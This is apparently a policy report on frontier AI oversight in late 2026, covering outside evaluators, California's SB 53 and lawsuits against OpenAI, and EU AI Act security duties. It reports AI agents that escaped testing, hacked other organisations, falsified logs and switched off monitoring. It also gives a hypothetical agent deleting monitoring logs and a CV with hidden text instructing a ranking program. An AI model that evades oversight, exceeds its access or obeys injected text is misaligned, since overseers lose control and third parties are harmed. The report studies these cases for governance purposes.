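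Anthropic's pledge would give evaluators broader access than OpenAI's agreements do, and the access would continue instead of ending after six weeks or four months. Amodei also wants the evaluators to verify that Anthropic keeps its safety promises, including any promise to slow the development of more capable models. But this compares a pledge with signed agreements, and OpenAI's own pledge in September sounded much more generous than the terms it agreed to in November.

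Charnock and colleagues suggest terms by which both companies can be judged. Evaluators should be able to see whatever an employee assessing the same risks could see, and a company that refuses a request should explain why. Assessment should be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The company could ask for narrowly defined redactions, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether anything removed was important to the conclusions.

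### Assessors who become colleagues

Close access can make assessors less willing to criticise. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he warned that auditors who have a desk and join the staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

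Capture means that a watchdog comes to serve the organisation it watches. This can happen without bribery, because an assessor who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be agreeable. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided balance of power between evaluators and the companies that let them in. Refusing a fee, as Transluce has done, removes one source of pressure, but assessors still need the company to give them access. Rotating the assessors would help, although each new team would have to spend some of its time learning how the company works.

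An assessor who uses a company's computers might also see slightly better behaviour from a model than an ordinary user would, because the assessor may look like an employee to the model. In August 2026 Transluce found that frontier models gave more cautious answers when they appeared to be talking to employees of AI companies, though the effect was small on average.

### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

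*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, is the largest study of this question, and its results are discouraging. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports, dated March 2023 to August 2026, by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contain 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

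Most of these findings did not need a response. The researchers selected 211 that identified a model or developer and described a possible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

The researchers then looked for a public response by the company to each of the 179. They counted only specific measures, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The measure had to be in proportion to the risk, and the company had to link it explicitly to the finding.

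| Findings of significant risk | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| With a qualifying public response | 25 | 14% |
| Without one | 154 | 86% |
| All | 179 | 100% |

Governments were not much more responsive. The researchers found signs that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 hazard findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% figure probably overstates how often companies did nothing, though nobody outside the companies knows the real share. A company may fix a flaw quietly because describing the repair would help attackers, or it may announce a new safeguard without crediting the outsiders who prompted it. If companies had privately dealt with half of the 154 findings, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%.

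Public evidence can also make companies look better than they are, because an announced fix may not work. In their summer review, METR and Redwood found a way for OpenAI's agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. They had not verified OpenAI's fixes when they published. They gave OpenAI their full 61-page report and published a broad summary.

Most of the evaluations in the Belfer study probably tested models from outside, so its results may not apply to embedded assessors, who can press for a repair in person and then check it. Assessors can use this advantage only if their agreement with the company lets them return. Charnock and colleagues recommend that each company also make a senior employee responsible for responding to the findings and publish a list of the recommendations it will adopt. The Belfer researchers similarly want formal rules for responding to findings,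 verifying repairs and following up, modelled on those for food, medicines, energy, transport and finance. Casper worked on both papers, so their recommendations are not independent.

### Audits that protect the largest firms

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group, also said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", and cited the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation. Such tools could include penalties or the power to delay a release until the company fixes a fault.

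A CDT paper that Bogen co-wrote in September warns of capture and "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A regulatory moat is a rule that protects established companies because newcomers cannot afford to comply. Hosting embedded assessors could have this effect because it adds a fixed cost that weighs most on small firms. Lawmakers can limit the effect by exempting those firms, as Illinois does.

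The paper also notes that the industry's proposals mostly concern catastrophic risks. An assessor looking for models that escape their controls will probably miss one that treats job applicants unfairly. Large companies may prefer this focus because civil rights problems are more likely to affect the products they already sell.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, have proposed the FRONTIER Act, a federal law that would place outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies. OpenAI supports it. Under the voluntary agreements, a company can offer assessors less than it promised or stop inviting them, a weakness that a legal requirement would remove.

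How much the law would achieve depends on details still in dispute. Broadband Breakfast lists who would license the auditors, who would pay them, and whether Congress would require companies to fix the faults the auditors find. If the law required companies to admit evaluators but let the companies choose which staff, documents and models the evaluators could access, it could make OpenAI's current terms the national norm.

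The act was still a proposal in late November 2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The accord states that its measures may eventually belong in law. The White House task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February. A federal audit law could replace Illinois's, which gives companies another reason to want one.

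## California's incident reports, whistleblower rules and lawsuits

Outside assessors see only what a company agrees to show them, but California requires AI developers to report certain failures to the state. The requirement comes from the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, had earlier written a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the vetoed bill would have required yearly outside audits and an off switch for models, neither of which SB 53 requires.

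Illinois later adopted the Act's definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. Every frontier developer, large or small, must report "critical safety incidents". Large developers face a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause doesn't cover smaller developers, so one that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

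### Four kinds of critical incident

The duty to report covers four situations:

- Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk, defined in the same way as in Illinois's law, comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

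SB 53 requires a developer to tell California about stolen model weights only if the theft leads to someone's death or injury. A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy the weights of the world's best model and run it for months without the developer having to report the theft.

### One incident, from discovery to the yearly summary

Suppose that on March 1, 2027, an engineer at a large developer discovers that a model used as an internal coding agent has been deleting entries from the log that the company's monitoring software reads.

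1. The company decides whether it has to report this. The model was doing ordinary work, so the exception for tests doesn't apply. The answer depends on whether the deletions show a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, a phrase the Act leaves undefined.
2. If the company concludes that they do, it has 15 days, until March 16, to tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, which could be the police instead of Cal OES.
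3. The company files its report through the online portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the model was in internal use. The company may amend it later.
4. Cal OES reviews the report. It may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security.
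5. On January 1, 2028, Cal OES sends the legislature and the governor a summary of the incidents it has reviewed since the last one, with names removed and the cases grouped together.

The first summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the state's register of agency reports (Cal OES's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). In the hypothetical case, the deleted log entries would take ten months to appear in a summary, perhaps as one of three cases of "deceptive behaviour". A reader would not learn which company or model was involved, how long the deletions went unnoticed or whether the company had fixed the problem. Because so few companies qualify as large developers, Cal OES may have to be especially vague to keep readers from guessing the company's name.

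The Act exempts the original report from California's public records law, so people outside government can't request it under that law. Even legislators may receive only a redacted copy (CalMatters, 2025).

Members of the public can use the same portal. This could matter when the victim notices an attack before the developer does, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. However, Cal OES must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public.

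### The July incident fell below the threshold

The break-in at Hugging Face was the first serious test of the reporting rule. On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to Mission Local, the law also did not cover later disclosures about Anthropic's and Meta's models, or an incident in May in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website.

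Most of this follows from the law's definitions. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, and a break-in at one company causes far less than the $1 billion in damage that would make it catastrophic. The case for reporting is stronger under the deception clause. The agents falsified parts of their activity logs, and the exception for tests designed to provoke deception may not apply, because OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. But the clause also requires that the deception show a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI had good reason to read that phrase narrowly, and the state evidently read it narrowly too.

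Californians learned about the incident because OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to disclose it. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The state can't easily find out, since a lack of reports could mean either that no incidents occurred or that companies didn't report them.

### How many reports an office can read

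A broader definition would catch more warnings but give Cal OES more reports to review. If the law covered every unauthorised action by a frontier model, and one official could review two reports a day, 80 reports would take 40 working days. Reviewing 3,000 reports would take 1,500 working days, or roughly a year's work for seven people. The few serious cases would also be easier to overlook among that many reports.

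Either volume is plausible. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A separate lawsuit by four nonprofits, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), refers to reports that several companies were investigating thousands of autonomous attacks and similar events.

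Eighty reports a year from one company seems manageable, so concern about overwhelming the office doesn't justify such a narrow definition. One compromise is to require a report whenever a model enters someone else's computers without permission, even if nobody is hurt. That rule would have covered the July incident and left out minor failures. But it would have missed an attack in which, the state alleges, OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to the company's own critical systems.

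### Secrecy protects the reports from everyone

The legislature kept the reports confidential because publishing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. In the hypothetical case, an attacker might learn from a published report exactly which log the monitoring software relies on, and rivals could learn how the company monitors its agents. Companies may also describe a failure more frankly if they don't expect the report to become public.

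Secrecy also prevents anyone outside government from rechecking California's incident reports, as was done when rechecking exposed New York City's weak enforcement of its hiring-audit law. If Cal OES misjudged or ignored a report, outsiders would probably not find out. Publishing each report a year after the company had fixed the flaw would reduce the risk of helping attackers, but SB 53 doesn't provide for this.

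### Which employees the law protects

An employee can reveal an incident that the company wrongly decided not to report. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who discloses a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee may go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

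Covered employees have strong protection. An employee who sues only has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even without the disclosure. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues and make a losing company pay the employee's legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the disclosures every quarter with directors, except any director the employee accuses.

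The whistleblower rules cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

In the hypothetical case, an engineer on the monitoring team would be covered, but a colleague who trains models and notices the same missing log entries probably would not be. The colleague would still be protected when reporting a violation of the Act, because SB 53 preserves California's older protection for all employees who report lawbreaking. But the new protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law probably would not apply. That is a serious omission, because SB 53 sets so few safety standards that a developer can do something very dangerous without violating it.

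The Act's new protection also doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or outside assessors. An employee who told a visiting researcher about the deleted entries would not be covered, even though such conversations are one of the main reasons for letting assessors in. Employees' reports to the attorney general, like the incident reports, are exempt from public records requests. The public will see only an anonymised yearly summary of them, starting in 2027.

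### Trust first, verification later

SB 53 is based on the "trust but verify" approach recommended in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, November 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California is putting this approach into practice. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which regulating too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by collecting evidence for later laws. Companies design their own precautions and disclose what they find, and the government checks their claims.

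After almost a year, checking is the less developed part of California's law. Singer and colleagues list basic choices that will shape how the law works, including which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They conclude that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They still call the law a critical first step, and note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar ones.

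One of the Carnegie report's writers has since moved to Cal OES and another to Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. All three organisations have a stake in the law. These moves give them useful knowledge, but the report can't be assumed to be impartial.

The July incident led OpenAI to pause training and rewrite its rules but triggered no mandatory report, which counts heavily against the law if its main purpose is to collect evidence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits and require companies to prevent such losses of control. Before SB 53 passed, a California State Assembly committee noted that the bill set no particular standards for what companies disclose. A developer can therefore comply by following a weak framework, as in Illinois.

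Defenders of SB 53 see its narrow scope as deliberate. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the aim as building the evidence needed for future regulation without freezing a valuable technology. A Cal OES spokesperson said the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, and Newsom's office said the law's designers expected to update it as threats changed. A narrow law is also easier to pass. SB 1047 would have required more but never took effect, and other states now have SB 53 as a model to build on.

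This is a good argument for having started with SB 53, but a weaker one for leaving it unchanged. In August 2026, even OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law by requiring monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed for the article, said competitors might be less able to absorb the costs, so the proposal might also protect OpenAI's lead.

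### Different rules in different states

Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois wrote three successive state laws on frontier AI, each building on earlier work, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) recounts. The laws share much of their wording, but companies still have to track the differences. California and Illinois compare as follows:

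| Rule for large developers | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2028 |
| Report critical incidents | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| File a yearly statement of owners and contacts | Not required | From January 2027 |
| Undergo a yearly outside audit | Not required | From January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

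A company can probably write one framework that satisfies both states, since they require it to cover ten similar topics. Reporting incidents is harder, because staff dealing with an emergency may have to apply several legal tests and notify several offices. SB 53 lets Cal OES accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict, but has no similar provision for another state's rule. It also stops California's cities and counties from adding new rules on catastrophic AI risk.

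The direct cost is probably small for the companies concerned. Five extra lawyers at $300,000 a year each would cost a developer $1.5 million, or 0.3% of revenue at the $500 million threshold. The burden grows as states regulate other uses of AI. California's legislature passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on August 31, 2026, and Newsom signed, among others, limits on firing workers by algorithm and mandatory child safety audits for some chatbots (Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*).

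OpenAI warned Newsom in 2025 about the cost of fragmented rules, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente*. In 2026 the company began to argue for "reverse federalism", in which states pass compatible laws that later form the basis of a national standard. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to discourage state rules. Wiener called it "absurd" for Washington to tell states not to act while passing no AI law of its own, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). A single federal law would remove most of the duplication, but a weak one could also remove Illinois's audits.

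### California sues OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July incident. The state alleges that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models and by letting its agents enter other people's systems. The state also alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

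According to the complaint, OpenAI removed protections from experimental models and tested them in an environment it should have known they could escape. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also alleges that other targets included websites, software databases and foreign government databases containing health information. No court has ruled on these allegations.

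Bonta called the July attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI itself reported these losses of control, and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. The complaint accuses OpenAI of refusing to detail all the incidents it knows about and of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

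California wants the court to order changes, including monitoring systems and secure testing environments, as Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to pay up to $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would come to

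80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

The total could be far higher if the court instead counted every customer misled by a false statement. Even so, the court-ordered changes would probably affect OpenAI more than the penalties would.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta had said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, so OpenAI may not remain the only target. The dispute over cooperation should be easier to settle than the one over safety,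 because the court can compare what the state requested with what OpenAI handed over.

### Why the state turned to older laws

SB 53 would have been a poor basis for most of this case. It requires developers to disclose risks and keep their promises, but does not forbid careless testing. The state's emergency office had also said that OpenAI did not have to report the July incident. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, and SB 53 forbids large developers to break their published frameworks. The penalty for that is a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which could be 400 times the penalty under the Unfair Competition Law, but SB 53 doesn't give the attorney general a way to make a company change how it tests models.

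The older laws do, and they apply to new technology without having to define it. SB 53 leaves them in force by stating that its duties add to those under other laws. The disadvantage of such general laws is that a developer cannot look up how secure a test environment must be to avoid counting as a public nuisance. OpenAI could also argue that it has already ended the nuisance by cutting frontier training off from the live internet.

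A lawsuit can uncover facts that SB 53 keeps from the public, since a court can force a company to produce documents and make witnesses answer questions. But it comes after the harm, may take years and could make companies less open. Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and switched off monitoring, and a rival's lawyers might conclude that publishing less is safer. However, the state also criticizes OpenAI in its complaint for withholding information, so publishing less also carries a legal risk.

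The nonprofits filed their suit four days before the state filed its own. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the same Unfair Competition Law. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, which goes much further than Bonta's call for safer testing. Unlike Bonta, they must show that they lost money or property, because the law requires this of private plaintiffs.

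## The European Union's security duties and their postponement

California and Illinois let frontier developers choose how well to protect their models, as long as they publish their practices and follow them. The European Union's AI Act, a broad law that entered into force in August 2024, sets its own security duties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to protect them since August 2025. Makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to meet separate requirements from August 2026. Six days before that deadline, a new law postponed those requirements to December 2027 or August 2028.

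### Which attackers a frontier developer must plan for

Under Article 55 of the Act, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. They must also secure the models and the computers that hold them. In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) published a Code of Practice that spells out these duties.

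Independent experts wrote the code, and signing it is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the code. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta has not signed the code. It has the same legal duties but must prove its compliance in another way.

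A signatory first writes a "Security Goal", which names the attackers its defences should stop. The full text, reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), requires the goal to cover insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any others the company expects. Under the code, these outside attackers have several months, a budget of up to €1 million and existing hacking infrastructure, but no initial access to the company. They closely resemble the crime syndicates that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop.

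The EU therefore has a minimum level of protection, which Illinois lacks. Companies must plan for attacks by foreign intelligence services only if they expect them, though the developer of one of the world's best models would struggle to argue that it expects none.

### From a goal to specific measures

The code pairs each security objective with at least one measure. A developer keeps a secure register of all the devices and places that store the weights, so that it can account for every copy. To prevent theft, it sets up alerts for copying to devices it does not manage, encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, and limits how fast data can leave. It reviews who and what may use the weights at least every six months. It also checks the backgrounds of staff who might gain access, and isolates running models so that they cannot copy themselves to other systems.

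A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. This flexibility suits companies with unusual systems but gives the AI Office more to judge. Some demanding measures, including confidential computing, also apply only "as appropriate".

The security rules stop applying to a model once anyone can download a more capable one, since a thief would then gain little by stealing it. This exemption is harder to apply to a model that is weaker overall than the downloadable one but better at hacking.

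### Outside tests and unredacted reports

Independent external evaluators must test each model for systemic risks, with two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. It can also skip them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. Developers may need the second exception fairly often, because few people specialise in testing frontier models.

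The code is more lenient about outside checks on security. It calls for independent reviews of a company's defences "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the company is the first to judge its own expertise. A developer could therefore have outsiders test whether its model helps people build weapons, while only its own staff test whether a thief could copy the model.

The AI Office sees more than officials in Illinois, who are entitled only to redacted audit reports. A developer must normally give the AI Office a report on its Security Goal, its protections and how they meet the goal by the time a model goes on sale. The developer may redact only what national security laws require it to. It must usually update the report every six months for its most capable models, and sooner if a serious incident or near miss undermines its case that the risks are acceptable.

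### How OpenAI describes its compliance

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is meant to satisfy both California's SB 53 and the EU code. For EU purposes, it serves as the public summary of a fuller framework.

| Task in the code | OpenAI's public description |
|---|---|
| Name the attackers to stop | Names no class of outside attacker |
| Register every copy of the weights | No mention |
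| Encrypt the weights | Encrypts them in storage and in transit |
| Review access at least every six months | "Regular review", with no interval |
| Limit how fast data can leave | Limits the rate of access, with no figure |
| Check the backgrounds of staff with access | Screens and trains employees and contractors |
| Isolate running models | Isolates them and restricts outgoing connections by default |
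| Confirm that the defences work | Red-teaming, other tests, SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification |
| Have external evaluators test the model | "May" seek input from them |

OpenAI calls its list of measures non-exhaustive, so the company could have measures that the list omits. It may also name its expected attackers in its reports to the AI Office, but the public cannot tell whether it is trying to stop criminals or states. OpenAI's use of the word "may" about external evaluation is a more serious weakness, because the code requires such evaluation unless one of the two exceptions applies.

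The company's evidence of good security includes the same two credentials that LiteLLM advertised before malware got into its software. Two months after OpenAI described its models as isolated by default, models it was testing broke out and reached Hugging Face. The description may have been accurate for most of OpenAI's systems, but the attack needed only one test environment.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the code might shape expectations for frontier AI worldwide. OpenAI's use of one document for California and Europe is a small sign of this, and it also keeps down the cost of complying with both.

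### Questions first, fines later

The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), it can also demand access to a model for testing, order a company to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, ask it to withdraw the model. The limit on fines depends on the company's size:

maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 3% of worldwide yearly turnover

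A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600 million, whereas Illinois can seek at most $3 million for a repeated violation.

The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues", and reserves its formal powers for cases where these are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

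The European Commission first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act on August 29. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes formal requests for information about model security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they reportedly included some of the most advanced developers. More than 30 companies received separate requests about training data and copyright. A company risks a fine merely for giving a false or incomplete answer.

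*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that in October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other firms. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It may not, because many of its duties begin when a company puts a model on the EU market, and the attacks happened during testing.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a summary from November 20, describes the power to fine model developers but mentions no fines imposed under it. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam said he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a single fine.

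Others want the Commission to act faster. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission, before its powers took effect, to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, said the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. The Commission also faces pressure from Washington. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

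Companies that build on a frontier model, such as the makers of the hypothetical dental email assistant, can complain to the Commission if they suspect that their supplier is neglecting its duties under the Act. Few small firms could gather much evidence, but the AI Office can demand records that these firms cannot.

### Hidden text in a job application

The postponed requirements cover two groups of high-risk systems. The first is AI for listed sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit, education and policing. The second is AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The dental email assistant would probably belong to neither group.

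Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be suitably accurate, robust and secure throughout its life. Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants, and an applicant uses white text on a white page of their CV to hide an instruction to rank them first. A recruiter would not see the instruction, but the program might follow it.

The official text, the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires the system to resist outsiders who exploit its flaws to change its results. Where appropriate, the company must also guard against poisoned training data, tampering with components it did not train itself, and attacks that extract confidential information. The company must state the system's accuracy in the instructions. The robustness requirement covers ordinary faults, such as misreading every CV with two columns, as well as attacks.

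Before selling the program, the company must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Among the listed sensitive uses, only biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, may need to be assessed by an outside body. The company would therefore assess its own ranking program, whereas New York City requires an independent audit of similar software.

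Makers of regulated products sometimes need an outside body to assess their AI systems, but some may rely on official standards instead. The EU has also reduced duplication between the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, its security law for digital products. A system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements counts as meeting the matching parts of Article 15 of the AI Act.

The Act could also help companies that depend on someone else's model. According to Legal 500, the 2026 amendments require makers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with suppliers of models, tools and components. The UK's voluntary code only recommends some of the help that a small firm needs from its supplier. The EU requirement is in the part of the Act that lawmakers postponed.

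### What compliance costs one firm or another

According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026), the Commission estimates the added cost at €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. The range applies to systems whose makers already follow product-safety and quality-management rules and can reuse some of that work, while other makers pay more. Mills gives no breakdown, so the cost of security cannot be separated from that of documentation or human oversight. The range also appears to leave out indirect costs, such as product work that engineers postpone.

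For a firm with several systems, a simple estimate is

total cost = number of systems × cost per system

The table applies this to two hypothetical firms.

| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems | 1 | 20 |
| Yearly revenue | €2 million | €1 billion |
| Compliance cost | €23,850 to €40,400 | €477,000 to €808,000 |
| Share of one year's revenue | 1.2% to 2.0% | 0.05% to 0.08% |
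| Maximum fine for most violations | €60,000 | €30 million |

The small firm spends 25 times as large a share of its revenue on compliance as the large firm. The real gap is probably wider, because the large firm can use one quality-management system and one legal team for all 20 products. Lawmakers have tried to narrow the gap by letting smaller firms simplify their documents and fit their quality management to their size. They also capped smaller firms' fines at the lower of €15 million and 3% of turnover, instead of the higher. The small firm's maximum fine is only about 1.5 to 2.5 times its compliance cost, so the risk of having to take its only product off the market may matter more than the fine.

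New York's bias audits offer an independent but narrow comparison. Auditors there have advertised prices from $1,950 to $9,000 for one program, for little more than a short calculation. The EU rules also require risk management, checks on training data, detailed records, human oversight and protection against attacks, so a cost several times higher is plausible. The maker of the ranking program should probably budget for more than €40,400, because hiring software does not usually come under product-safety rules.

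### Why lawmakers moved the dates

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) entered into force on July 27, 2026. It left the duties of frontier developers in place.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Fines for those developers; most duties to disclose AI-generated content |
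| December 2, 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026 | Requirements for high-risk systems in listed sensitive uses |
| August 2, 2028, instead of August 2, 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products |

The EU delayed these duties mainly because the technical standards were late. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of security but does not define "appropriate". A harmonised standard would set out specific tests and precautions for reaching that level. Once the Commission has published a reference to such a standard, regulators presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The existence of the ETSI standard for AI security does not by itself give companies this protection.

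Without harmonised standards, the ranking program's maker would have to guess how many kinds of hidden text to test for. It might pay for too much testing, or a regulator might later decide that it had done too little. Regulators in two countries might also reach different conclusions about the same program. The Parliament and Council concluded that keeping the original date could raise costs significantly.

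The regulators were not ready either, because member states had been slow to set up the national authorities that would enforce the rules and the arrangements for approving outside assessors. To ease the shortage of assessors, the new law lets bodies already approved under certain product laws assess AI systems for 18 months. They will need full approval to continue after that period ends in late January 2028, about six months before the requirements for products begin.

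The extra time may not be enough. In late November 2026 the Commission still had not adopted its final guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Legal 500 points out that the new deadlines are fixed regardless of when the standards appear. Companies could reach December 2027 without finished standards, the same problem they had in 2026.

### What the delay costs

Until the new dates arrive, the Act does not require the maker of the ranking program to protect it against hidden text or poisoned data. Other laws may still apply, and customers can demand security in their contracts. But applicants have no contract with the maker and cannot inspect the program, so they depend most on the postponed rules.

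A high-risk system already on the market before its deadline has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. If the company sells a single copy of its program in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design for years without meeting Article 15. It would also have a reason to avoid a major redesign, even one that made the program safer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

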